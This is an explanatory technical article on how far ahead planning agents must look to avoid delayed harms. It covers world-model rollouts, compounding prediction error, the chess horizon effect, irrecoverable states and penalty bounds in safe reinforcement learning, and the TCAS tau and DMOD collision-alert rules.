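# How far ahead must a planning agent imagine to stay safe?

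## How a planning agent looks ahead

A planning agent is a program that predicts where each possible course of action would lead and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Robots, self-driving cars, insulin pumps and programs that operate a computer can all work this way. The agent uses an internal model of the world to predict a limited number of steps ahead. Events after the last step don't affect its choice unless the designers account for them in some other way, such as with a learned estimate of later harm or a rule that every plan must end in a state the agent can safely hold.

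For many tasks, the cut-off does little damage. It becomes a safety problem when an action causes harm much later, because every simulated step of a plan can then look harmless even though the plan ends badly.

### World models and rollouts

The internal model is called a world model. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define it as a predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on the agent's actions. They trace the idea to an early design by Schmidhuber that paired a controller with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

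The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The state may be a few physical quantities or a long list of numbers extracted from camera images. In *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model also predicts a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a separate safety cost, which records harm or a broken safety rule.

Suppose a controller fills a tank. The state is the water level and the valve position. Given a level 30 cm below the brim and an open valve, the model predicts the level 0.1 seconds later. The controller then feeds that prediction back into the model with another action to predict the level at 0.2 seconds. A chain of such predictions is a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the imagination horizon, H. The agent looks ahead by H times the length of a step, so ten steps of 0.1 seconds cover one second.

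A "step" can mean different things within one system. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner in which each planner step covers five environment steps. A horizon of 5 therefore reaches 25 environment steps ahead, while the goals lie 100 steps away.

A full cycle of planning runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the world and estimates the current state.
2. It generates many candidate plans, each a sequence of H actions.
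3. It rolls out every candidate in the model.
4. It adds up the predicted rewards of each rollout and penalises or rejects those with too much predicted cost.
5. It carries out the first action (or the first few) of the best plan, throws the rest away, and returns to step 1.

The last step is replanning. Engineers call the whole cycle model predictive control, and chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s, mostly with simple linear models.

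A longer horizon makes the search harder even when the model is good. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 10 million different ten-step plans and about 95 trillion twenty-step ones, so planners test only a sample. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated navigation task. One of them, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of action sequences and then concentrates the next batch around the best ones. With 512 sequences per round, its average score fell from 2.58 at a horizon of 20 to 1.22 at a horizon of 30. The score of a planner that combined sampling with numerical optimisation fell only from 2.34 to 2.26. Each horizon had its own world model, which could also have affected the scores, but the second planner's steadiness suggests that the first planner's drop came from its sampling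 rather than from a worse model.

### Planning in the moment and training in imagination

The cycle above runs while the agent is acting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this decision-time planning and gives two well-known examples: PlaNet, which plans in a compact state learned from images, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. In the alternative, background planning, the agent uses the model between interactions with the real environment to improve a policy, a rule that maps each state directly to an action. Neither style has replaced the other. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that modern decision-time planners can match or beat background planners at both learning a task and transferring to a new one.

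Each time a decision-time planner chooses an action, it considers only outcomes within its horizon, H. If H is 10 steps, a harm at step 11 has no effect on the choice.

A short horizon limits background planning less, as *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) shows. The agent stores the states it has visited, picks some at random, and uses its model to run a short rollout from each. The tasks last 1,000 steps, yet the rollouts on one of them, a hopping robot, grow only from 1 step to 15 during training. Because the rollouts start from states throughout the agent's recorded experience, they cover late parts of the task as well as early ones. A learning algorithm then uses them to estimate the total reward still to come from each state, with no cut-off at the end of the rollout, and information about a distant event can pass backwards from state to state through these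 estimates. The horizon does limit how far the model can stray from recorded experience. A harm that lies further than that from every state the agent has visited never enters the training data, and the agent won't detect it when it acts, because the finished policy does not look ahead. Wang and colleagues add that such a policy can keep the biases of the imagined experience even after the model is gone.

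### The discount factor

A second setting, the discount factor γ, also makes distant events count for less. Most learning agents multiply each reward by γ, a number below 1, once for every step into the future, so the total they maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Designers can discount costs the same way.

With γ = 0.99, an event 10 steps away keeps 90% of its weight, an event 100 steps away 37%, and an event 500 steps away 0.7%. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a harm that arrives 50 seconds after the action that caused it counts for less than a hundredth as much as the same harm now. Researchers often summarise the reach of a discount by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here is 100 steps, or ten seconds. Lobel and Parr (2024) note in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the discount is also equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process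 ends.

In a ten-step rollout, a discount of 0.99 barely reduces the weight of later rewards, so how far ahead the agent looks depends almost entirely on the cut-off. For a policy that learns from estimates of all future reward, the discount is the main limit.

### How prediction error grows

An agent with too short a horizon can look further ahead, but its prediction errors compound. From the second step on, the model works from its own previous prediction, including any mistakes. A small error in a robot's predicted speed becomes an error in its predicted position, and then perhaps in whether it is predicted to touch an obstacle.

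A standard bound limits how bad this can get, measured in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model's prediction for the next state differs from the truth by at most e from any state, then after t steps the predicted distribution of states differs from the true one by at most t × e. Janner and colleagues prove this by induction. The two distributions agree at the start, and each step adds at most e to the distance between them, because carrying the existing disagreement forward cannot enlarge it.

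The effect on a plan's score follows by addition. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step t is off by at most t × e. Summing over steps 0 to H − 1 gives at most e × H(H − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr sharpen the result. Total disagreement can never exceed 1, and they show that at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap between the two distributions survives each step. For e = 0.01 the numbers are:

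| | H = 10 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible summed reward | 10 | 50 |
| Largest error in the state distribution after H steps (t × e) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Largest error in summed reward, simple bound | 0.45 | 12.25 |
| Largest error in summed reward, sharper bound | 0.44 | 10.5 |

Under the simple bound, the maximum error becomes about 27 times as large when the horizon is five times as long. As a share of the highest possible score, the maximum error rises from 4.5% to 24.5%.

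Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that the sharper bound is exact. Reversing their example gives a safety problem. One state is safe, and the other is harmful and permanent. The model predicts that an agent in the safe state will stay there forever, but in reality the agent has a 1% chance of entering the harmful state at each step. The model's one-step prediction is off by only 0.01, but over 50 steps it predicts no chance of harm when the true chance is 39.5%.

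This is a worst case, and real models often do much better. For the model in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, the error after 15 planner steps was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, up from about 7% after one step. On the hopping robot, Janner and colleagues found their model accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, though shorter ones trained a better policy, and 500 steps were too many. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) disputes that accumulation is the main reason for learned models' poor record. It argues that nearly every method that learns from single steps accumulates error at least linearly with the horizon, so the poor record more likely comes from one-step errors that never met the theory's conditions.

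A planning agent picks the plan with the best predicted score out of hundreds or thousands, so it tends to favour plans whose scores the model overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats this as the principal failure of long-range planning and proposes measuring the gap between a policy's value over H steps in the model and its value over H steps in reality. This is a sensible check on the model, but it can't show whether H is long enough, because both values leave out everything after step H.

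### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programs isolate the problem of the cut-off because the rules determine exactly what position follows each move, so there are no prediction errors to compound. Early programs still made a kind of mistake that several researchers noticed from the 1950s on. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named it the horizon effect and attributed it to an interaction between the rule for stopping the search and the formula that scores the final position. When the program chooses a move, it ignores anything the formula cannot detect in that final position.

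*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) opens with a revised version of the paper, which contains the classic example. A program playing White searches three half-moves deep. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop, which has only one retreat, where a second pawn can trap it. The program searches the retreat and finds that the bishop is lost. It then tries pushing a pawn of its own to attack a black knight. Black's best reply is to capture that pawn, and then the bishop retreats. The push, the capture and the retreat use up the three half-moves, so the search stops just before the move that traps the bishop. The program counts the bishop as safe and only a pawn as lost, so it plays the pawn push.

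On the next turn the threat is still there, so the program looks for something else to give up and will probably trade a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The first remedy was to search unsettled positions further. Before scoring a final position, the program plays out the pending captures until the position is quiet, which is called quiescence search. This prevents the crudest blunders, such as taking a defended rook with the queen because the recapture lies one half-move beyond the search. It does not prevent the loss of the bishop, because the move that traps the bishop is not a capture. Greenblatt, who wrote the strongest program of the late 1960s, had his program follow each new best line two half-moves further to see whether the advantage held. That is deep enough to show that the bishop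 is lost. The check still misses threats that need two or more moves, and Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the effect. His own program applied the same rules in the final check as in the main search.

### Three ways to miss a harm

A planner can miss a harm that comes after the last step it imagines, even if its predictions are perfect. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports experiments that replaced a robot's learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. Planning still failed when the target lay beyond the five-step rollout. The target was a goal, but the planner's score also leaves out any hazard beyond the last step.

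Harm may also occur within the rollout but be predicted wrongly. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* reports the rate of a similar failure, using ten-step plans and a learned safety condition. After a plan that met the condition in the model, a real violation followed within ten steps about once in 2,000 steps for most planners, and once in 900 for the worst. After a plan that failed the condition, the rate was about once in 30 for most planners. Failing the condition therefore helps predict violations, but some violations still follow plans that met it. Some of these may come from later replanning rather than from the original forecast, since the agent does not carry out the whole plan.

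Finally, the model may predict the harm correctly while the score leaves it out. If the tank controller's score counts only litres delivered, correctly predicting an overflow won't change the controller's choice. Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing this from a wrong prediction, so that a missing objective isn't mistaken for a fault in the model. An objective can also account for harm only partly. A limit on average cost can allow a few severe accidents, and a discount can shrink a late harm until it no longer affects the choice.

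Replanning helps with wrong predictions, because every new observation replaces the model's guess about the present and resets the count of accumulated steps to zero. It helps much less with a harm beyond the horizon, because the horizon moves forward only as fast as time does. In the tank example, the level rises 1 cm per second with 30 cm to go, and the valve shuts five seconds after the command. The controller looks one second ahead and replans ten times a second. For 29 seconds every rollout ends below the brim, and leaving the valve open scores best. The overflow first appears in a rollout four seconds after the last moment when the command could have prevented it. By then the tank is already in an irrecoverable state, meaning that it is not yet overflowing but no action can prevent the overflow.

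The chess programs also replanned on every move, but their searches detected the error only after a move that could not be undone. In the bishop's case, replanning increased the loss because each new search found another piece to sacrifice for a short delay. Replanning prevents a late harm only if the harm comes within the planning horizon while some action can still avert it. For the tank, that requires a horizon of just over 50 steps instead of 10.

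## A braking car and the point past which no action helps

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its brakes can reduce its speed by 6 m/s every second. It needs 15/6 = 2.5 seconds and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop. An obstacle is 17 m ahead, and the road is too narrow to swerve. To a planner that simulates only one second, every plan looks safe, because the car will cover at most 15 m at its present speed. But the car is already 1.75 m too close to stop, and full braking would only lower its speed at impact to 4.6 m/s.

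Replanning makes little difference here, and the planner may do even worse. Suppose it earns reward for distance covered and rejects any plan with a predicted collision. When the obstacle is 15 m away, it can still find an acceptable plan that brakes late in the coming second, so the car keeps its speed for now. The planner runs out of acceptable plans only when the obstacle is 12 m away, because full braking from there leads to an impact exactly one second later. The car hits the obstacle at 9 m/s, about twice the speed it would have had if it had braked at 17 m. Berliner's chess programs similarly delayed a loss until it fell beyond their search depth.

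From 17 m, a car under full braking reaches the obstacle after 1.74 seconds, so a planner using 0.1-second steps must look 18 steps ahead to discover that every plan ends in a collision. The hardest case is an obstacle just inside 18.75 m, which the braking car touches at almost no speed after nearly 2.5 seconds. The planner needs 25 steps to distinguish this case from one in which the car stops in time. That number doubles to 50 at 30 m/s, or at 15 m/s on a wet road that halves the grip.

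### Irrecoverable states and the horizon H*

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) illustrates its theory with two cars approaching a pedestrian, one with room to stop and one without. The engineer lists the states that count as safety violations, such as a car touching a person. A state is irrecoverable if it is not a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one. The theory treats both kinds of state as unsafe and all others as safe. The engineer doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states, because that would require full knowledge of how the world responds to each action.

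The theory also requires a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions leads to a violation within H* steps. H* is the longest that the best possible evasion can delay a violation that is already certain. It is 25 steps for the car, provided the car never exceeds 15 m/s, and about 50 for the tank with the slow valve. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines the same quantity for individual states, where a state is k-irrecoverable if a violation must follow within k steps. The car at 17 m has k = 18, and H* is the largest k of any irrecoverable state.

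With a perfect model, a planner that looks H* steps beyond its next action can recognise every action that would make harm certain. This assumes a limit on how long a doomed state can last, and some useful mathematical models have no such limit. In the standard equations for a pencil standing on its point, the time to fall grows without limit as the initial tilt shrinks. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) rely on the same assumption in *Safe Value Functions*. They note that smooth models often predict an unbounded time to failure even when they are accurate enough for control, and they regard this as a fault of the models because real failures don't take arbitrarily long. Even so, an engineer may not be able to get a usable value of H* from such a model.

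### How large the penalty must be

A learning agent that maximises reward needs a reason to stay out of irrecoverable states. Thomas and colleagues provide one by changing the reward. An agent that commits a violation stays in that state for ever and receives −C at every step. They prove that the penalty is large enough if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards the task can give in one step and γ is the discount factor.

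The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H* steps before the penalties begin. With discounting, that course is worth at most (r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*)/(1 − γ). A safe action leads to a safe state, from which, by definition, some course of action avoids violations for ever. Even if that course earns only r_min at each step, it is worth r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the first amount to be smaller than the second, and solving for C, gives the rule. Every safe action then has a higher value than every unsafe one, so an optimal policy always takes a safe action when there is one. (Strictly, the unsafe action itself uses up a step before the H* steps begin, so the exponent should be H* + 1, but the difference is small.)

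Take rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. If H* is 10, the agent can earn at most 9.6 before the violation, after discounting, and the penalties have to cancel that. A C of 0.11 is enough because the agent pays it at every later step. For longer delays the numbers are:

| H* | Delay at 0.1 s per step | Smallest C | Total penalty at the violation, C/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 0.11 | 11 |
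| 25 (the car) | 2.5 s | 0.29 | 29 |
| 100 | 10 s | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 50 s | 151 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 100 s | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The most an agent can earn in this task is 100. For H* up to 100, the penalty is of the same order as the rewards. At 1,000 steps it is 23,000 times the largest possible total, because discounting reduces the weight of a harm that far away to 0.004%. A hazard that took 3,000 steps (five minutes) to unfold would need a C of about 12 trillion. In theory the guarantee holds for any finite H*, but for slow hazards it requires penalties that no learning algorithm could use.

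Massiani and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, every penalty above a certain threshold leads to a policy that is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. But they add that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the problem numerically unstable. With the table's penalty of 2.3 million, for example, an action with an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of an immediate violation carries an expected penalty of about 230 points, more than twice what the agent could earn in its whole life. Small errors in the estimates would then be enough to stop the agent from doing anything useful, so a penalty large enough for the slowest hazard makes it far too cautious about the fast ones.

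A larger discount factor lowers the smallest C, which depends on how H* compares with the effective horizon. With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, and the smallest C for H* = 1,000 falls from 23,000 to 1.7. But the agent must then learn to estimate rewards and harms over about ten times as many steps, which is harder.

### When the model may be wrong

The penalty rule assumes that the agent can compute the true value of each action, which requires a perfect model. To relax this assumption, Thomas and colleagues let the model predict a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the worst state in the set, assuming that it acts as well as possible from there. Repeating this calculation until the values stop changing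 gives a worst-case value for every action. If the model is calibrated, an action's worst-case value is never higher than its true value.

By the paper's main theorem, if at least one action in a state has a worst-case value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. This is because the penalty C keeps the true value of every unsafe action below that level, and an action's worst-case value is never higher than its true value. With rewards between 0 and 1, the level is zero, so any action with a worst-case value of zero or more is safe.

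Suppose the car's model puts its braking deceleration between 5 and 7 m/s². In the worst case, the car needs 22.5 m to stop. If an obstacle is 25 m ahead, braking passes the test. If it is 20 m ahead, no action passes, even though the real car could stop in 18.75 m. The theorem then guarantees nothing about what the agent does next. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen in states far from the recorded data, where the set has to be large to be sure of containing the truth. They think the condition plausibly holds for states the agent has already visited.

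Because the values carry later consequences back from state to state, the theorem requires only short predictions from the model. An agent with correct values can therefore avoid a harm 25 steps away without simulating all 25 steps at once. The theorem depends on H* through C.

### SMBPO and its experiments

The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), adds the penalty to the method of Janner and colleagues, which trains a policy on short rollouts from recorded states. The agent first collects data by acting at random. After each episode, it retrains an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each learn to predict the next state, and recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. For each step of an H-step rollout, it picks one of the networks at random. It trains its value estimates and its policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps,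 and any imagined step that ends in a violation gets the value −C/(1 − γ).

The proof does not cover the program that Thomas and colleagues tested, which is less cautious than the theorem assumes. The agent could treat the ensemble's predictions as the set of possible next states and plan for the worst of them. They found that this made the agent too conservative and harmed exploration, so SMBPO averages over the models. If one network in five predicts a fall, the fall gets a fifth of the weight, whereas worst-case planning would give it all the weight. The ensemble also isn't guaranteed to be calibrated, because all the networks can be wrong in the same way.

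H* is also unknown in practice, so the designer chooses the rollout length H and hopes that it exceeds H*. Raising H makes this more likely, but it also lets errors compound over more steps. If H is too short, C is too small as well. Suppose the real H* is 100 and the designer sets both the rollouts and the penalty for 10 steps. C is then 0.11 when it should be 1.7. If the agent can either get full reward for 100 steps followed by a certain violation, or stay permanently safe with a reward of 0.5 per step, an optimal policy under that penalty picks the violation. It would choose the safe course only if the reward there were about 0.6 or more per step. The rule for C covers the worst case, so a smaller C can still work when safe behaviour earns a high reward.

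The 2021 experiments use four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earns reward for moving forward. The cheetah commits a violation when its head touches the ground, and the others when they fall over. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the robots would not learn safety from the task reward. They tried H = 5 and H = 10, found 10 slightly better and used it throughout, with γ = 0.99.

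Thomas and colleagues ran every algorithm five times with different random seeds and plotted the policy's reward against the violations committed during training. Four of the competitors were model-free, meaning they learned from real experience without a world model. SMBPO matched or beat them on reward with a fraction of their violations. Janner and colleagues' method, without the penalty, learned about as quickly but violated the safety rule more often. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower progress. SMBPO still committed some violations, which an agent that begins by acting at random can hardly avoid.

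A weakness of the comparison is that it doesn't show how the model-free methods would have done with more far-sighted safety critics. Each method's critic is a learned estimate of the chance of a later violation, with its own discount factor. Thomas and colleagues followed an earlier paper's tuning procedure, tried discount factors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and settled on 0.5 for the cheetah and 0.6 for the other robots. Those values give effective horizons of 2 and 2.5 steps.

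Such short-sighted settings may have been competitive because the hazard was falling, which is fast. A body drops one metre in less than half a second. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, found a similar time scale for a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a network to predict whether the robot would get through the next H steps without failing, and used its predictions to correct risky actions. Under disturbances that the robot had not met in training, 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance of safety and performance. With 50 steps, the network was harder to train and tended to be overcautious. SMBPO's success with ten-step rollouts is good evidence that short horizons are enough for hazards this fast, but hardly any evidence that they are enough for harms that take minutes.

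### Hazards that involve chance

The theory so far assumes that every action has one definite result. An appendix to the paper by Thomas and colleagues sketches an extension to actions with random results, but includes no experiments on it. An action is p-irrecoverable if, even with the best behaviour afterwards, the probability of a violation at some point is at least p. The assumption about time is now that, after such an action, the probability of a violation within H steps is at least q, whatever the agent does.

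The derivation does not give a usable rule. It requires qγ^H to be larger than p, but according to the appendix q can't exceed p, and γ is below 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty meets the condition. Correcting the algebra would not be enough to fix this. Two actions with risks just under and just over p are almost equally dangerous, but only the first counts as acceptable, and a small difference in reward can outweigh any penalty applied to both. The argument would need a clear gap between the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions.

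Massiani and colleagues also use a small example to argue that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks in which the designer allows some risk. One action is safe and gives no reward, and the other gives a reward and then leads to failure. The designer is willing to accept the second action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is slightly too low, and never takes it if the penalty is slightly too high. At the exact balance point, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so always failing scores as well as failing 10% of the time. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the penalty framework to a world with chance events and calls a state "irrecoverable" only if it leads inevitably to a violation. By that definition, a car that will crash unless the pedestrian happens to jump aside is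 still recoverable.

### Finding H*, or doing without it

Later work has mostly kept the assumption and treated H* as a setting to adjust. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if the risk of harm is too high. They assume that any excessive risk shows up within H* steps, and they justify this with the examples of a car's stopping distance and a submarine that runs out of oxygen if it fails to surface. They advise relying on prior knowledge of the system or raising H* until the agent is as safe as required. When the agent has to learn its model, the amount of experience needed for their guarantee grows with the square of H*, so a hazard that develops ten times more slowly requires a hundred times as much data.

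Another drawback of raising the horizon until the agent is safe is that the designer may see no improvement along the way. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied a shield's lookahead from 6 to 200 steps in several small simulated worlds. In one called "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its choice for 100 steps. The road with the higher reward carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. At each of the lookaheads of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps, the figure fell to zero. A designer who stopped testing at 75 would have concluded that lookahead made no difference. Safety improved gradually in another world, "gravity", where the agent collects rewards close to a well that can drag it in. The share of unsafe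 episodes fell from 47.1% at 6 steps to 4.0% at 100 and 1.5% at 200, while the average reward dropped from 24.6 to 1.2.

An agent can also try to learn the delay from experience. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) labels every state the agent has visited with the number of steps that then passed before a violation. A network learns to predict the probability of each delay, and the agent receives these predictions as part of its observations. This is the closest anyone in this line of work has come to measuring time to harm, but it does not measure H*. The labels record how soon harm followed the agent's past behaviour, which may have been clumsy, whereas H* concerns the best possible evasion. The designers also cap the delay at a value much shorter than the task, and every state in an episode without a violation gets that value.

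*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) calculates a penalty without H*, for tasks that eventually end and without discounting. The penalty is the range of possible rewards, multiplied by the longest expected time to the end of the task and divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. That measure is 1 when actions have definite results, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and a longest expected time of 1,000 steps, the penalty is 1,000, applied once, compared with the 2.3 million in the table above. It grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially because no discount shrinks the late harm. The longest expected time and the effect of the agent's choices are both hard to measure, so the algorithm instead uses the gap between the lowest and highest values it has learned so far. The agent starts with no penalty and has to enter unsafe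 states before it learns to avoid them.

Other methods drop the time limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a family of methods in which the agent estimates the worst safety reading that will ever occur if it behaves as safely as possible. For the car, the reading could be how far it has gone past the near edge of the obstacle. With the obstacle 20 m away, a car under full braking stops 1.25 m short, so the worst reading is −1.25 and the state is safe. At 17 m the worst reading is +1.75, and the state is irrecoverable. A late harm counts as much as an early one. But the agent still has to learn this estimate from data, so the estimate will miss any slow harm that doesn't appear in the data.

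A designer can also require proof of safety instead of searching for harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a state counts as recoverable only if a backup controller can bring the system within N steps to a region where it can stay safe. If N is too small, the agent performs worse because it rejects some recoverable states, whereas too small an H makes it less safe. Luo and Ma, who also worked on the penalty rule, took a similar approach in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021). They start from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and learn a function that marks out a region the policy will not leave. Their agent committed no violations during training on simple tasks described by two to four numbers, where earlier methods needed hundreds of violations to reach decent rewards.

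## Aircraft that approach each other slowly

The time left before impact is a good measure of danger for the braking car because the obstacle in front of it stands still, but it can mislead for aircraft. Two aircraft flying almost side by side can be a few hundred feet apart and still minutes from meeting, until a small turn by one cuts that time to seconds. The collision-avoidance system on today's airliners would miss this danger if it relied on time alone, so its designers added a minimum distance instead of making it look further ahead.

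TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II) is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Regulators require it on airliners, and about 30,000 aircraft have it (Suchy, 2024, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*). About once a second, it queries the transponders (radio units that reply with data such as altitude) of nearby aircraft and calculates where each aircraft is. It can issue a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

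TCAS II assumes, without any learning, that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction. *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes how the system responds when the other aircraft counts as a threat. It projects that aircraft's path to the point of closest approach, then projects its own aircraft's path twice, once with a climb and once with a descent, and normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. This amounts to a rollout of two candidate plans, and the system replans by revising it every second. According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS cuts the number of near mid-air collisions by more than 90%.

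### Tau and the alert thresholds

The system times its alerts by a quantity called tau, an estimate of the seconds left until the aircraft are closest:

tau = range / closing speed

The range is the straight-line distance between the aircraft, and the closing speed is how fast that distance shrinks. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour) have a tau of 30 seconds. A vertical tau is the difference in altitude divided by the rate at which that difference shrinks. Both taus must be below a threshold before the system issues an instruction, except that a small enough altitude difference passes the vertical test whatever the vertical tau is. The examples below assume that the aircraft are at the same altitude, so they always pass the vertical test.

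The thresholds rise with altitude. The last column gives a minimum distance, DMOD, explained below.

| Altitude (ft) | Traffic advisory, tau (s) | Instruction, tau (s) | DMOD for instructions (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 |

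Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, the threshold for an instruction is 25 seconds. The FAA expects the pilot to react within 5 seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 ft per minute. In 25 seconds, this maneuver moves the aircraft about 460 ft up or down. The system aims for at least 350 ft of vertical separation at this altitude, which takes about 21 seconds, so the threshold leaves a few seconds to spare.

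### An alert at 420 feet

At a closing speed of 500 knots, a 25-second threshold triggers an instruction when the aircraft are 3.5 nautical miles apart. At 10 knots, it triggers one when they are about 420 ft apart. Aviation engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, so two aircraft closing at 10 knots at the same altitude are already in a near mid-air collision when the instruction arrives.

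If both aircraft kept flying straight, the pilots would still have their 25 seconds. But suppose both are flying at 250 knots, and one begins to turn towards the other just as the instruction sounds. It turns at an ordinary rate of 3 degrees per second and straightens out after 10 degrees. The closing speed rises from 10 to 53 knots, and the aircraft meet after about six seconds. The pilot has spent five of those seconds reacting, so the aircraft has moved only about 4 ft vertically.

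Recalculating tau every second helps only if the aircraft are further apart when the turn starts. If they are 0.2 nautical miles apart, tau is still 72 seconds at the start of the turn and there has been no instruction. Tau drops below 25 seconds during the turn, but the aircraft meet about 15 seconds after the turn starts, which is too soon to gain 350 ft.

### The minimum distance

DMOD, short for "distance modification", covers these cases. Within that distance, the range test is met whatever the closing speed. Outside it, the system uses a modified tau, where r is the range:

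modified tau = (r² − DMOD²) / (r × closing speed)

When r is much larger than DMOD, this is almost the same as plain tau. As r shrinks towards DMOD, modified tau falls to zero. With DMOD at 0.55 nautical miles and the threshold at 25 seconds, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Closing speed (knots) | Range at alert, plain tau (nautical miles) | Range at alert, modified tau (nautical miles) | Time to meeting from the modified range, if nothing changes |
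|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 211 s |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 36 s |
| 500 | 3.47 | 3.56 | 26 s |

The change hardly matters for fast encounters, but in the slow one it triggers the alert at more than eight times the distance. If the same 10-degree turn began at 0.59 nautical miles, the pilots would have about 41 seconds.

A distance rule works here because the distance between the aircraft can't change nearly as abruptly as their closing speed, which a turn can change within seconds. Plain tau treats the closing speed as fixed. Kuchar (2006) explains in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, a note from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that modified tau allows for an intruder that accelerates towards the aircraft at a third of g. Starting from no closing speed, such an intruder covers 0.55 nautical miles in 25 seconds, which matches the DMOD for that time,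 and the same calculation gives every other DMOD in the table to within 0.02 nautical miles. The distance rule is therefore a time rule that assumes the intruder accelerates towards the aircraft instead of flying straight at a constant speed.

A longer time threshold would be a poor substitute. For plain tau to trigger an alert at 0.59 nautical miles when the closing speed is 10 knots, the threshold would have to be 211 seconds. At a closing speed of 500 knots, the same threshold would trigger alerts for aircraft 29 nautical miles away, about twice the 14 nautical miles at which TCAS has to track other aircraft reliably.

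The minimum distance causes needless alerts. Aircraft landing on parallel runways may fly closer together than DMOD on purpose, with each crew watching the other aircraft. The FAA reports that such approaches often cause nuisance instructions, especially when the runways are less than 0.20 or 0.35 nautical miles apart. It also reports that in most cases where pilots don't respond to an instruction, the reason is that they have the other aircraft in sight or are on parallel approaches. A filter now cancels instructions when the aircraft are likely to pass well to the side of each other, but it needs steady tracks. Suchy notes that unless both aircraft fly very straight, an instruction can still occur when they are 3 nautical miles apart.

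### When modified tau gives the wrong time

Modified tau works well as an alarm, but TCAS also uses it to determine whether the pilot should climb or descend. That depends on where the aircraft will be when they pass each other, so the system must estimate when that will happen. It uses modified tau as the earliest possible time and plain tau, which Kuchar calls true tau, as the latest. The time between them is the critical interval. The system projects both altitudes in straight lines, calculates the vertical separation at the start and end of the interval, and uses the smaller value. If the lines cross within the interval, it counts the separation as zero.

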